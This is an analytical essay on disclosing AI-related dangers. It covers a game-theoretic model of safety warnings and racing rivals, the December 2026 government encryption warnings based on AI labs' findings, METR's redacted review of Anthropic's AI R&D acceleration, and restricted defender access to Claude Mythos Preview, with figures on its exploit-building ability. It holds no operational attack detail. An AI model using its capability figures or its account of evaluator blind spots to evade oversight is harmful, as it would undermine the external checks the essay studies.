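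A sender that warns receives a return, b, which includes the reduction in its own expected losses from an accident and any outside reward, such as publicity or a government subsidy. The sender pays to prepare the warning, and it loses money if the rival speeds up. An advanced sender loses more because it has a valuable lead to protect.

The rival gains more from speeding up if the sender of the warning is advanced, because it could otherwise lose a market to the sender. But a confirmed danger also makes speeding up riskier for the rival, which would suffer from an accident too. Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the sender is advanced and nothing if it isn't. The rival gives up 2 to speed up, and a confirmed danger adds an expected loss of another 2. After a warning, the rival gains by speeding up only if the chance that the sender is advanced is above 40%.

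| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of developers with a dangerous finding that are advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Chance of an advanced sender at which the rival breaks even by speeding up after a warning | 0.4 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced sender if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced sender if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| b | Sender's return from a public warning, before preparation costs and any loss to the rival | 1.4 or 2.1 |
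| B | Return at which the rival becomes certain to speed up after a warning | 2.8 |
| x | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | b / B |

If q is no greater than u, the rival never speeds up after a warning, because too few developers with dangerous findings are advanced. If q is greater than u, Ding showed that

x = b / B, where B = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

This holds until b reaches B, after which the rival always speeds up. In the example, B = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings when b is 1.4 and after three quarters when b is 2.1.

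### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

The rival speeds up after some warnings and not after others, even when the warnings are identical, because neither response would last if the rival always gave it. Suppose b is 1.4. If the rival sped up after every warning, an advanced sender would lose 2 to gain 1.4, so it would stay silent. Only less advanced developers would issue warnings, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. If the rival never responded, both kinds of sender would be equally willing to issue warnings. The rival would then believe that 60% of warnings came from advanced senders, which is enough to make speeding up worthwhile. The rival therefore speeds up just often enough to keep that share at 40%, where it gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

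When b is 1.4 and the rival speeds up half the time, an advanced sender expects to lose 1 to the rival and will warn only if preparation costs less than 0.4. A less advanced sender expects to lose 0.5 and will warn if preparation costs less than 0.9. If two developers hold identical evidence of the same danger, the one with the more advanced project is more likely to keep quiet, because it has more to lose to a rival and not because it wants to protect the public from dangerous information.

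Take 1,000 developers with dangerous findings, 600 of them advanced, and suppose their preparation costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5:

| Return from warning (b) | Advanced developers that warn | Other developers that warn | Share of warnings from advanced developers | Chance the rival speeds up after a warning | Times the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 48 | 72 | 40% | 50% | 60 |
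| 2.1 | 72 | 108 | 40% | 75% | 135 |
| 2.8 | 96 | 144 | 40% | 100% | 240 |

A government that raised the return from 1.4 to 2.1 by paying for warnings would get 50% more of them. The rival would speed up more than twice as often, but it would still put the chance that a sender was advanced at 40%. Ding points out that someone who checked only the number and technical content of published warnings would not notice that the race had sped up. The rival's estimate stays exactly the same only because there is one rival with one break-even point. If rivals have different costs, the estimate rises slightly as the reward grows, but rivals still speed up more often.

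Developers may all stay silent if the return is no larger than K_L. A developer that expected its rival to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project would not warn, and without any warnings, the rival would never learn that this inference was wrong. Ding considers this outcome fragile because less advanced developers would benefit from warning under a wider range of rival responses than advanced ones would.

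### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose the sender can show its evidence to the defenders privately. If this is the only way to report, and if it reaches the same defenders as a public warning and never leaks, then the rival learns nothing and keeps to its schedule. Any developer that could prepare a report for less than 1.4 would send one. In the example, 280 of the 1,000 developers would do so, compared with 120 when they could only warn in public.

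A confidential channel will probably reach fewer defenders than a public announcement. If it reaches far fewer, public warnings alone may be safer, even though they make the rival hurry. Ding also analysed what happens when developers can use either channel.

Suppose the confidential channel has a return of 1.2 instead of 1.4. An advanced sender then gains an extra 0.2 by going public but risks losing 2 if the rival speeds up. If that risk were above 10%, every advanced sender would choose the confidential channel. Only less advanced developers would then warn in public, so the rival would stop responding to public warnings. If the risk were below 10%, every sender would go public, and the rival would have reason to speed up every time. The chance of the rival speeding up therefore settles at 10%, down from 50%.

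The 1,000 developers now issue about 173 public warnings and 75 confidential reports, and the rival speeds up about 17 times instead of 60. Defenders learn of more than twice as many dangers. The rival still sees a 40% chance that a public sender is advanced. But this works only if the confidential channel is nearly as useful as the public one. If its return were below 0.4, nobody would use it, and the rival would again speed up half the time.

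In Ding's numerical example, adding a confidential channel cut the chance that the rival would speed up after a public warning from about 61% to 8%. Warnings reduced accident risk more than six times as much with the channel as without it.

This argument is the strongest formal case for some secrecy in AI safety, but it supports only confidential disclosure. The defenders see all the evidence, and the only party left out is a competitor whose help they don't need. A channel that excludes the competitor is useless when the competitor must change course, as in the example of five developers using the same dangerous training method. The competitor then needs evidence that it can nearly verify for itself, and it may also learn from that evidence how far ahead the sender is.

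### When warnings still reduce accident risk

Even without a confidential channel, a public warning can do more good than harm. In Ding's numerical example, defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces the risk on average if the rival is less than 75% likely to speed up.

With these figures, each warning in the table lowers the risk by 1 percentage point when b is 1.4. When b is 2.1, there are more warnings, but the extra haste cancels the whole benefit. When b is 2.8, each warning raises the risk by 1 percentage point, even though every warning is true and defenders act on it.

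Ding proved that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when the sender's only return is a lower chance of an accident. The sender would share in the damage, so it would prepare a warning and accept a faster rival only if the protection outweighed the danger from the rival's haste. The guarantee fails when there are outside rewards, because a developer that gains publicity, legal protection or a subsidy by warning may do so even if the warning reduces safety overall.

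A small reward for warning can still be worthwhile, because a developer that would bear little of the damage from an accident otherwise has too weak a reason to warn. In the example, accident risk is lowest when b is 1.05. Developers then issue 90 warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings, and each warning reduces the risk of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, so together they prevent about 1.35 accidents. When b is 1.4, developers issue 120 warnings, but these prevent only 1.2 accidents.

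Confidential reporting makes it safer to offer larger rewards for warnings. If a government pays the same amount for public and confidential reports, the payment gives an advanced developer no extra reason to report publicly. The rival then speeds up rarely enough that each warning still reduces the risk on average, however large the reward.

### What the argument assumes

Every warning in Ding's model is verified, so the rival never has to wonder whether the sender is exaggerating. That doubt is the whole problem in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*. The defenders in Ding's model never have to decide whether to trust the sender either, so the model can't show how they would respond to an unexplained warning. If jbash is right that people ignore such warnings, a developer that hid its reasons from the defenders as well as the rival would lose the protection that made the warning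 worth sending.

Ding also assumes that a warning reveals only the danger. Anthropic's April announcement included results from tests of the model's abilities, so readers learned about Anthropic's progress directly. A developer that left out such results might give its rivals less reason to hurry, without withholding anything that defenders need. Ding's analysis further assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival instead.

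In the model, the confidential channel never leaks, but a real one might. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, which test AI models, warns that an institute could damage its relationship with AI companies by passing on pre-release test results, because valuable information might reach the companies' competitors. An advanced developer that expects leaks has less reason to report confidentially.

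Nobody has measured how often a safety warning makes a competitor speed up, and the values of q, u, b and the losses in these examples are invented. OpenAI expanded defenders' access to its cybersecurity models a week after Anthropic's announcement, and The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this in effect a direct response. But the access programme had been running since February, and Ding notes that nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's schedule. Giving defenders more access may also reduce the danger, so the expansion may not be the kind of haste that Ding models.

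There is better evidence that companies respond quickly to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This was a mathematical contest, with no safety warning that might have made OpenAI more cautious.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see that they are behind. They analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps. Unsafe choices brought a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance of a setback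 was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were falling behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

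This fits Ding's assumption that a developer hurries when it thinks a rival is ahead. But the researchers found the pattern only after their original predictions failed, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings and saw exactly where their opponents stood, whereas Ding's rival has to infer this from a warning.

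Ding suggests using changes in reporting rules to measure how selectively developers publish warnings. If a law made every developer report its dangerous findings to an oversight body, researchers could compare those reports with the warnings developers had chosen to publish. To find out whether a warning had made a competitor hurry, they would also need to know the competitor's schedule before it heard the warning, and companies usually keep their schedules secret.

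## The encryption warnings of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, the US government urged organisations to replace much of their encryption quickly, without saying what was wrong with it. AI companies had privately reported weaknesses to the government, but nearly everyone who had to do the work could only guess at the reasons. By contrast, software vendors who get a private report usually get the full explanation too.

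The government wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These computers use quantum physics to solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary machines can. According to the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a powerful enough quantum computer could break many of the encryption methods in common use.

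### What each statement disclosed

On 30 November, two days before the warning, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices, the structures that several of the new post-quantum standards rely on. The results were separate from the warning, though people soon confused the two. Anthropic had shown them to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and the cryptographers' group, CIRG, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of publication. They found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Any specialist could check their conclusion against the published results.

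On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reproduces the notice, in which the agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. The same day, the NSA issued the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* with the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office (ONCD). Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then declared their strong support.

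The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, followed with a short statement late on 3 December (NIST 2026). Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings.

| Statement | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, 2 December | AI companies had reported discoveries that weaken some encryption in use | The companies, the discoveries and the algorithms at risk |
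| Three agencies, 2 December | The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" | The same |
| Eight companies, 2 December | Their support for adopting the new standards as soon as possible | Any reasons of their own |
| NIST, 3 December | It had assessed Anthropic's reported research and still trusted the new standards | The algorithms at risk, and whether its confidence took account of the private discoveries |
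| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models; the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics; the new standards did not share them | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

In its own notice on 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint government statement of the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

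Both could be true, because the NSA also wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose an attack becomes practical in five years. A military plan that must stay secret for twenty years is already at risk if an adversary has copied the encrypted version, while a card payment made today is probably safe. The agencies left readers to work this out, and many who did not run classified networks couldn't tell which of the two texts was meant for them.

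### How outsiders inferred a likely target

The advice surprised the security writer Bruce Schneier when he read it on the morning of 3 December (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust an algorithm more the longer it survives their attempts to break it, and the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Schneier reasoned that if AI had become good at finding weaknesses, the new algorithms should be more vulnerable than the old ones. Without knowing the government's reasons, he couldn't tell whether switching would make people safer.

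He looked for an answer in the guidance that accompanied the NSA notice. In it, the agency told operators to record which algorithms each of their systems used and to check particularly for those missing from its approved lists, and gave examples. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used library of cryptographic code, had already studied the examples. Much of the web's encryption relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Valsorda noticed that the NSA still accepted two of the larger curves, but that its wording ruled out the popular 256-bit ones, including P-256. The NSA did not single out RSA, the other main method of older encryption. Valsorda inferred that the hidden discovery probably concerned the 256-bit curves.

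Schneier had quoted this analysis by 7:25 the next morning, less than a day after the notice. He later added to his post that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken", though he did not know the details. He explained that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system.

None of the five statements named an algorithm, so the only evidence of the target is an inference and an anonymous report. The inference is weak because the NSA was describing algorithms that its existing lists already left out, so it may have been restating old policy rather than referring to the new discovery. Schneier's source is separate evidence only if that person had seen the findings. Readers can't tell whether they had or were repeating other cryptographers' guesses, in which case the report adds almost nothing to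 Valsorda's analysis.

If Valsorda was right, the identity of the endangered algorithm stayed secret for about a day, much as jbash's prediction about hints would suggest. Knowing which algorithm to attack is still far short of knowing how to attack it, and the two laboratories didn't disclose their methods. The NSA had little room to make its guidance vaguer, even though everyone else could learn from it too, because an organisation with thousands of systems can't decide which to replace first unless somebody tells it which algorithms to look for.

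### Conflicting advice

People who knew more than the public gave advice that was hard to reconcile. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company "were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk, a much broader warning than Valsorda's inference. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

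Other experts also urged calm. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported their view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) pointed to a "strange tension" between the notice's urgency and its six steps, which start with taking an inventory. The complaint is fair, though most large organisations do have to start with an inventory.

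The people best placed to clear up the confusion were silent. Christopher Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, understood that the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). If they spoke, they risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers. NIST published only its brief statement and did not link to it from its home page or news pages. Soghoian thought NIST's sentence expressing confidence in the new standards referred to the lattice research and not to the private discoveries. For about two days, Schneier's worry about the replacement had no official answer that clearly covered the findings behind the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI gave one on 5 December, writing that the new standards rely on different mathematics.

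That sentence partly disclosed the reasons, apparently at little risk. Defenders learned from it that the remedy would work, while attackers learned only where not to look. The government could presumably have said the same thing on 2 December.

The uncertainty also reached the market for bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with signatures that depend on elliptic curves. Shostack pointed to a "breathless" Wall Street Journal story about fears of a bitcoin doomsday. The Rupture Brief reported that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on 5 December, the day of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether bitcoin's curve was in danger, so anyone who traded on the news had to guess about the risk.

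Soghoian worried most that organisations would rush an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing software that could not handle the new date. A rushed replacement costs more than a planned one and can knock out important systems during the work. He cited a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause. He was making a forecast, and did not report any failures that the warnings themselves had already caused.

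Anthropic's lattice research, done in the same month on a neighbouring subject, came with reasons, while the withheld findings did not. The lattice results could have caused a panic, since they concerned the algorithms that everyone was supposed to adopt. But cryptographers had two weeks to study them in confidence and could then explain in public why the standards still held. With the withheld findings, equally capable people spent their time studying the examples in a government checklist. By staying silent, Anthropic, OpenAI and the government gave up the chance for experts to examine the findings and explain them to the public. This doesn't show that the companies should have published, because the withheld findings are probably much more dangerous.

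### Who had already seen the reasons

At first sight, the unexplained warnings seem to have worked. Eight of the world's largest technology companies endorsed the guidance on the day it appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also backed the warning. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He also saw no immediate threat.

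But many of these people were not acting on an unexplained warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries, the NSA had briefed the British agency, and somebody had briefed Cloudflare. The other five companies may also have been briefed, or may have endorsed the guidance because it matched what they already planned. The laboratories' new deadlines are good evidence that the danger is real, since the laboratories know the details and are paying to avoid it. But those deadlines don't show how a company responds to a warning without knowing the details.

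If influence means changing a decision, signing a letter in favour of faster migration doesn't count until the company migrates faster. NIST came closer to changing a decision. According to Soghoian, it promised to soon release a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older algorithms, though it is not clear how much the agency knew about the private findings.

Writers who apparently had no briefing gave more modest advice. In *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the database specialist K. Brian Kelley (2026) told his readers to take a deep breath because there was a lot they didn't know. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) told ordinary users to keep their software up to date and said industry needed to make a big and urgent push.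 None of these writers rejected the warning for lacking reasons, which is some evidence against jbash's boldest claim, but accepting it didn't require them to give anything up.

### Why a ready replacement reduces the need for reasons

Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy could keep their advice short because better algorithms already existed. Installing an update gives users the same protection whether the flaw lies in P-256, in RSA or in something nobody has guessed, so they can act correctly without knowing where the flaw is.

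Organisations had planned to make this change anyway. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, all new purchases for national security systems must use approved quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and every such system must be quantum-resistant by 2035. President Trump had signed an order in June 2026 to speed up the transition, and Kelley says people had more recently been working towards 2029. For a company with such a plan, heeding the warning adds only the expense of moving sooner. If the warning is a false alarm, the company is still protected against quantum computers.

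The earlier rule of thumb, which weighs the loss from a precaution against the probability and size of the harm, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if its encryption were broken, initially puts the chance of this at 0.5%, and would prevent all of the harm by acting in time. The last row of the table uses the same harm and initial belief for an AI developer that would lose $25 million by delaying a model. All the figures are invented.

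| What the listener must do | Loss from acting | Belief needed to act | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring forward a planned switch in an orderly way | $1 million | 1% | 2 |
| Bring forward a planned switch in a rush, with some outages | $5 million | 5% | 10 |
| Make a switch it had never planned | $10 million | 10% | 22 |
| Delay an AI model | $25 million | 25% | 66 |

The worrier from the earlier example, whose unexplained warnings have a likelihood ratio of 3, could persuade only the first company. The careful researcher, with a ratio of 30, could persuade all three companies but not the developer. Even an argument that survived checking, with a ratio of 40, would not persuade the developer. A developer that was more worried at the start, like the one in the earlier example, would need less evidence, but the gap between the rows would remain. The second row also accounts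 for Soghoian's fear, since a disorderly switch raises the standard of evidence that a sensible company should demand.

The warning also mattered because it came from the NSA. Many cryptographers distrust the agency, but it employs a great many mathematicians and rarely issues such warnings. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that the warning was "quite rare" and had surprised him. Schneier wrote that the agency does not make such statements lightly. In terms of the earlier calculation, they thought the agency's rate of false alarms was low, so its warning alone had a high likelihood ratio.

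The NSA also has power over some of the people it warns. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's notice went to the operators and vendors of national security systems, who already faced a deadline on 1 January. A vendor that ignored the advice would risk losing government customers, whatever it believed about the mathematics.

Private briefings also helped because outsiders who couldn't judge the findings could see that a British agency and a large internet company had seen something that alarmed them. This support is less independent than it looks, since the British agency got its information from the NSA. But Whitehouse vouched for the discovery in his own name, and his agency would lose credibility if the finding turned out to be unfounded.

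### If the warning had been to stop

A safety researcher who asks a developer to stop training a model usually has none of these advantages. The researcher may work for a small nonprofit that has no power over the developer and no long record of warnings for it to judge. No alternative method is ready that would produce an equally capable model without the danger. The developer wasn't already planning to stop in 2029, so it can't just move the date forward. It would bear the whole loss from stopping, and would have nothing to show for the delay if the alarm proved false.

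The developer would also need other developers to stop. A bank that upgrades its encryption protects its own customers even if its rivals do nothing, although both ends of a connection must support the new method. An AI developer, like the five in the earlier example, has to believe that enough others have accepted the warning, which is much harder when the warning comes without reasons.

A company told to change its encryption knows exactly what to install, but an AI developer may need to know the reasons for a warning to work out which step of its training method to change.

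Within days of the encryption episode, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). According to Constantin (*NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026), the rules might require researchers to hold security clearances and might give the government a first look at their findings, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work. Wheatley (*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, 2026) reported that the NSA had told them to stop. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026), so it is uncertain whether the companies paused at the agency's request.

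If the report of a pause is right, three competitors stopped a line of research within about a week, which is faster than jbash's account would suggest. But at least two of them knew the full reasons for stopping, because they had found the weaknesses themselves. All three also gave up only one narrow activity and could keep training and selling their models.

Some also doubted that stopping would help. Schneier had written on 3 December that OpenAI was telling its researchers to stop doing cryptography, and he thought this would gain a few months before open-source models caught up. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Replacing the algorithms protects people even if adversaries catch up, which a pause does not do.

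### What nobody can yet measure

Nobody knows how many organisations have sped up their migration because of the warnings. A week is too short for most of them to finish an inventory, let alone replace anything. The 1 January deadline makes the warnings' effect harder to measure, since a vendor that hurries in December may be responding to a date it has known about for years. To separate the effect of the warnings from that of the deadline, researchers would need to compare organisations that sell to the US government with similar ones that don't, and to know how quickly both groups were moving in November.

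It is also unclear how much the withheld reasons would have added. The government issued one version of the warning to everyone, so there is no comparison group of companies that received the full explanation. Cloudflare and the other briefed companies can't serve as one because they differ from the rest in too many ways, including the number of cryptographers they employ.

If the laboratories eventually publish, it should become clear whether Valsorda identified the right target. Until then, an organisation that concentrated on its 256-bit curves can't tell whether it put its most exposed systems first or assigned its best engineers to the wrong ones.

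Anyone can connect to a public website and see whether it offers post-quantum encryption, so counts of the websites that do, taken before and after 2 December, would give a rough measure of how much the pace of adoption changed. They would miss the systems that Shostack expects to be hardest to change, which run on software nobody maintains any more.

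## Ways to be believed without publishing the reasons

The NSA vouched for a warning in December, but few safety researchers can get a national security agency to do that. A researcher who wants to keep the reasons private can still give listeners something to check, such as a reviewer's report or a document whose contents will come out later. Listeners still have to trust someone, but these substitutes change whom they have to trust and for how long.

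### An outside reviewer

In the LessWrong argument over timelines, the critic wanted Alice to tell her secret to Carol, whom both Alice and the listener trusted. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took on Carol's role at Anthropic in 2026 to try to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If each model helps to build the next, AI could advance faster than people can assess its risks.

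Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said it would let evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's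 records of how they performed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose if Anthropic did so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could not discuss,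 including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

Readers can still check part of the argument. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

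But the most important scores belong to models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed except for one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. The scores of the unreleased models make that hard to argue. Readers can follow this reasoning but have to take those scores on trust. They can also check only part of the case for the 80%, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

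The best evidence that the reviewer was useful comes from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which only an insider could do. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

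### How much a reviewer's independence matters

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples starts with a 5% belief in a danger and hears that a reviewer has checked the hidden argument and found no flaw. If the reviewer is as reliable as the developer's own engineers, the likelihood ratio is 40, as before, and the developer's belief rises to 68%. But if the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the reviewer would endorse anything, the probability of an endorsement is 0.82 if the danger is real and about 0.12 if it is not. The ratio falls to about 7 and the belief to 27%, which is barely enough to delay a product. If that chance is 20%, the belief reaches only 17%, and the developer ships the product.

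A modest doubt about the reviewer removes most of the value of the review, however carefully the reviewer worked. So it matters that METR disclosed a conflict of interest on its team. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

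A reviewer's public disagreement is more reassuring than any disclosure, because it shows that the reviewer does not endorse everything. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised its use of a staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access, so METR did not lose its place as a reviewer by disagreeing.

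The company still decides what the reviewer looks at. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. In September, Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A reviewer's warning is still worth listening to under these conditions, but a reviewer who reports no danger may have examined only what the company chose.

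Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report led many people to expect faster progress. He found this odd, since people inside the laboratories had been saying for some time that what they knew was alarming. Outsiders may have discounted those statements as self-interested and trusted METR more. But the report also contained new figures, so the reaction doesn't show how much METR's word alone would have changed people's expectations.

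Not everyone was satisfied. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, but did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

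Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reason is an argument against telling competitors, not a parliamentary committee. The company could still worry about leaks, but that is a reason to be careful about how the committee reads the document. White's letter cited both commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, so outsiders again can't tell which mattered more.

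### Access for selected defenders

Someone giving a warning can also let chosen people use the dangerous system and see what it does, instead of giving them only a conclusion, as METR does with its readers. Anthropic (2026) did this on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that make or depend on critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

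*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack and join these into a complete one. The discovery of flaws worried the company less.

Anthropic published a lot about Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company released a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had published such a description without selling the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several repaired flaws in enough detail for any specialist to check. One let an attacker crash a machine over the network and had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found it took about a thousand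 runs and cost under $20,000.

They also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. They added in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attack can reach, so these were not complete attacks on a real browser.

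Most of the findings were withheld, because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues claimed that thousands of them were serious. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Readers had to trust the contractors and assume that the 198 reports were typical of the rest.

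A Glasswing partner could run the model on its own code and see whether it found real flaws, so it didn't have to trust Anthropic much. Everyone else had to judge by the partners' behaviour. That is useful evidence, since a bank doesn't assign engineers to repair flaws that don't exist, but not all of the partners were impartial. Amazon and Google, for example, are investors in Anthropic.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected that restricting access to the model kept independent researchers from checking Anthropic's claims. Sam Altman questioned Anthropic's motive, accusing it of "fear-based marketing." Later evidence addresses one of these doubts more than the other.

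Outside firms confirmed nearly all of the findings they checked, and maintainers have patched hundreds of flaws. This has largely settled whether the flaws were real, though Mythos Preview was not the only model that had found them.

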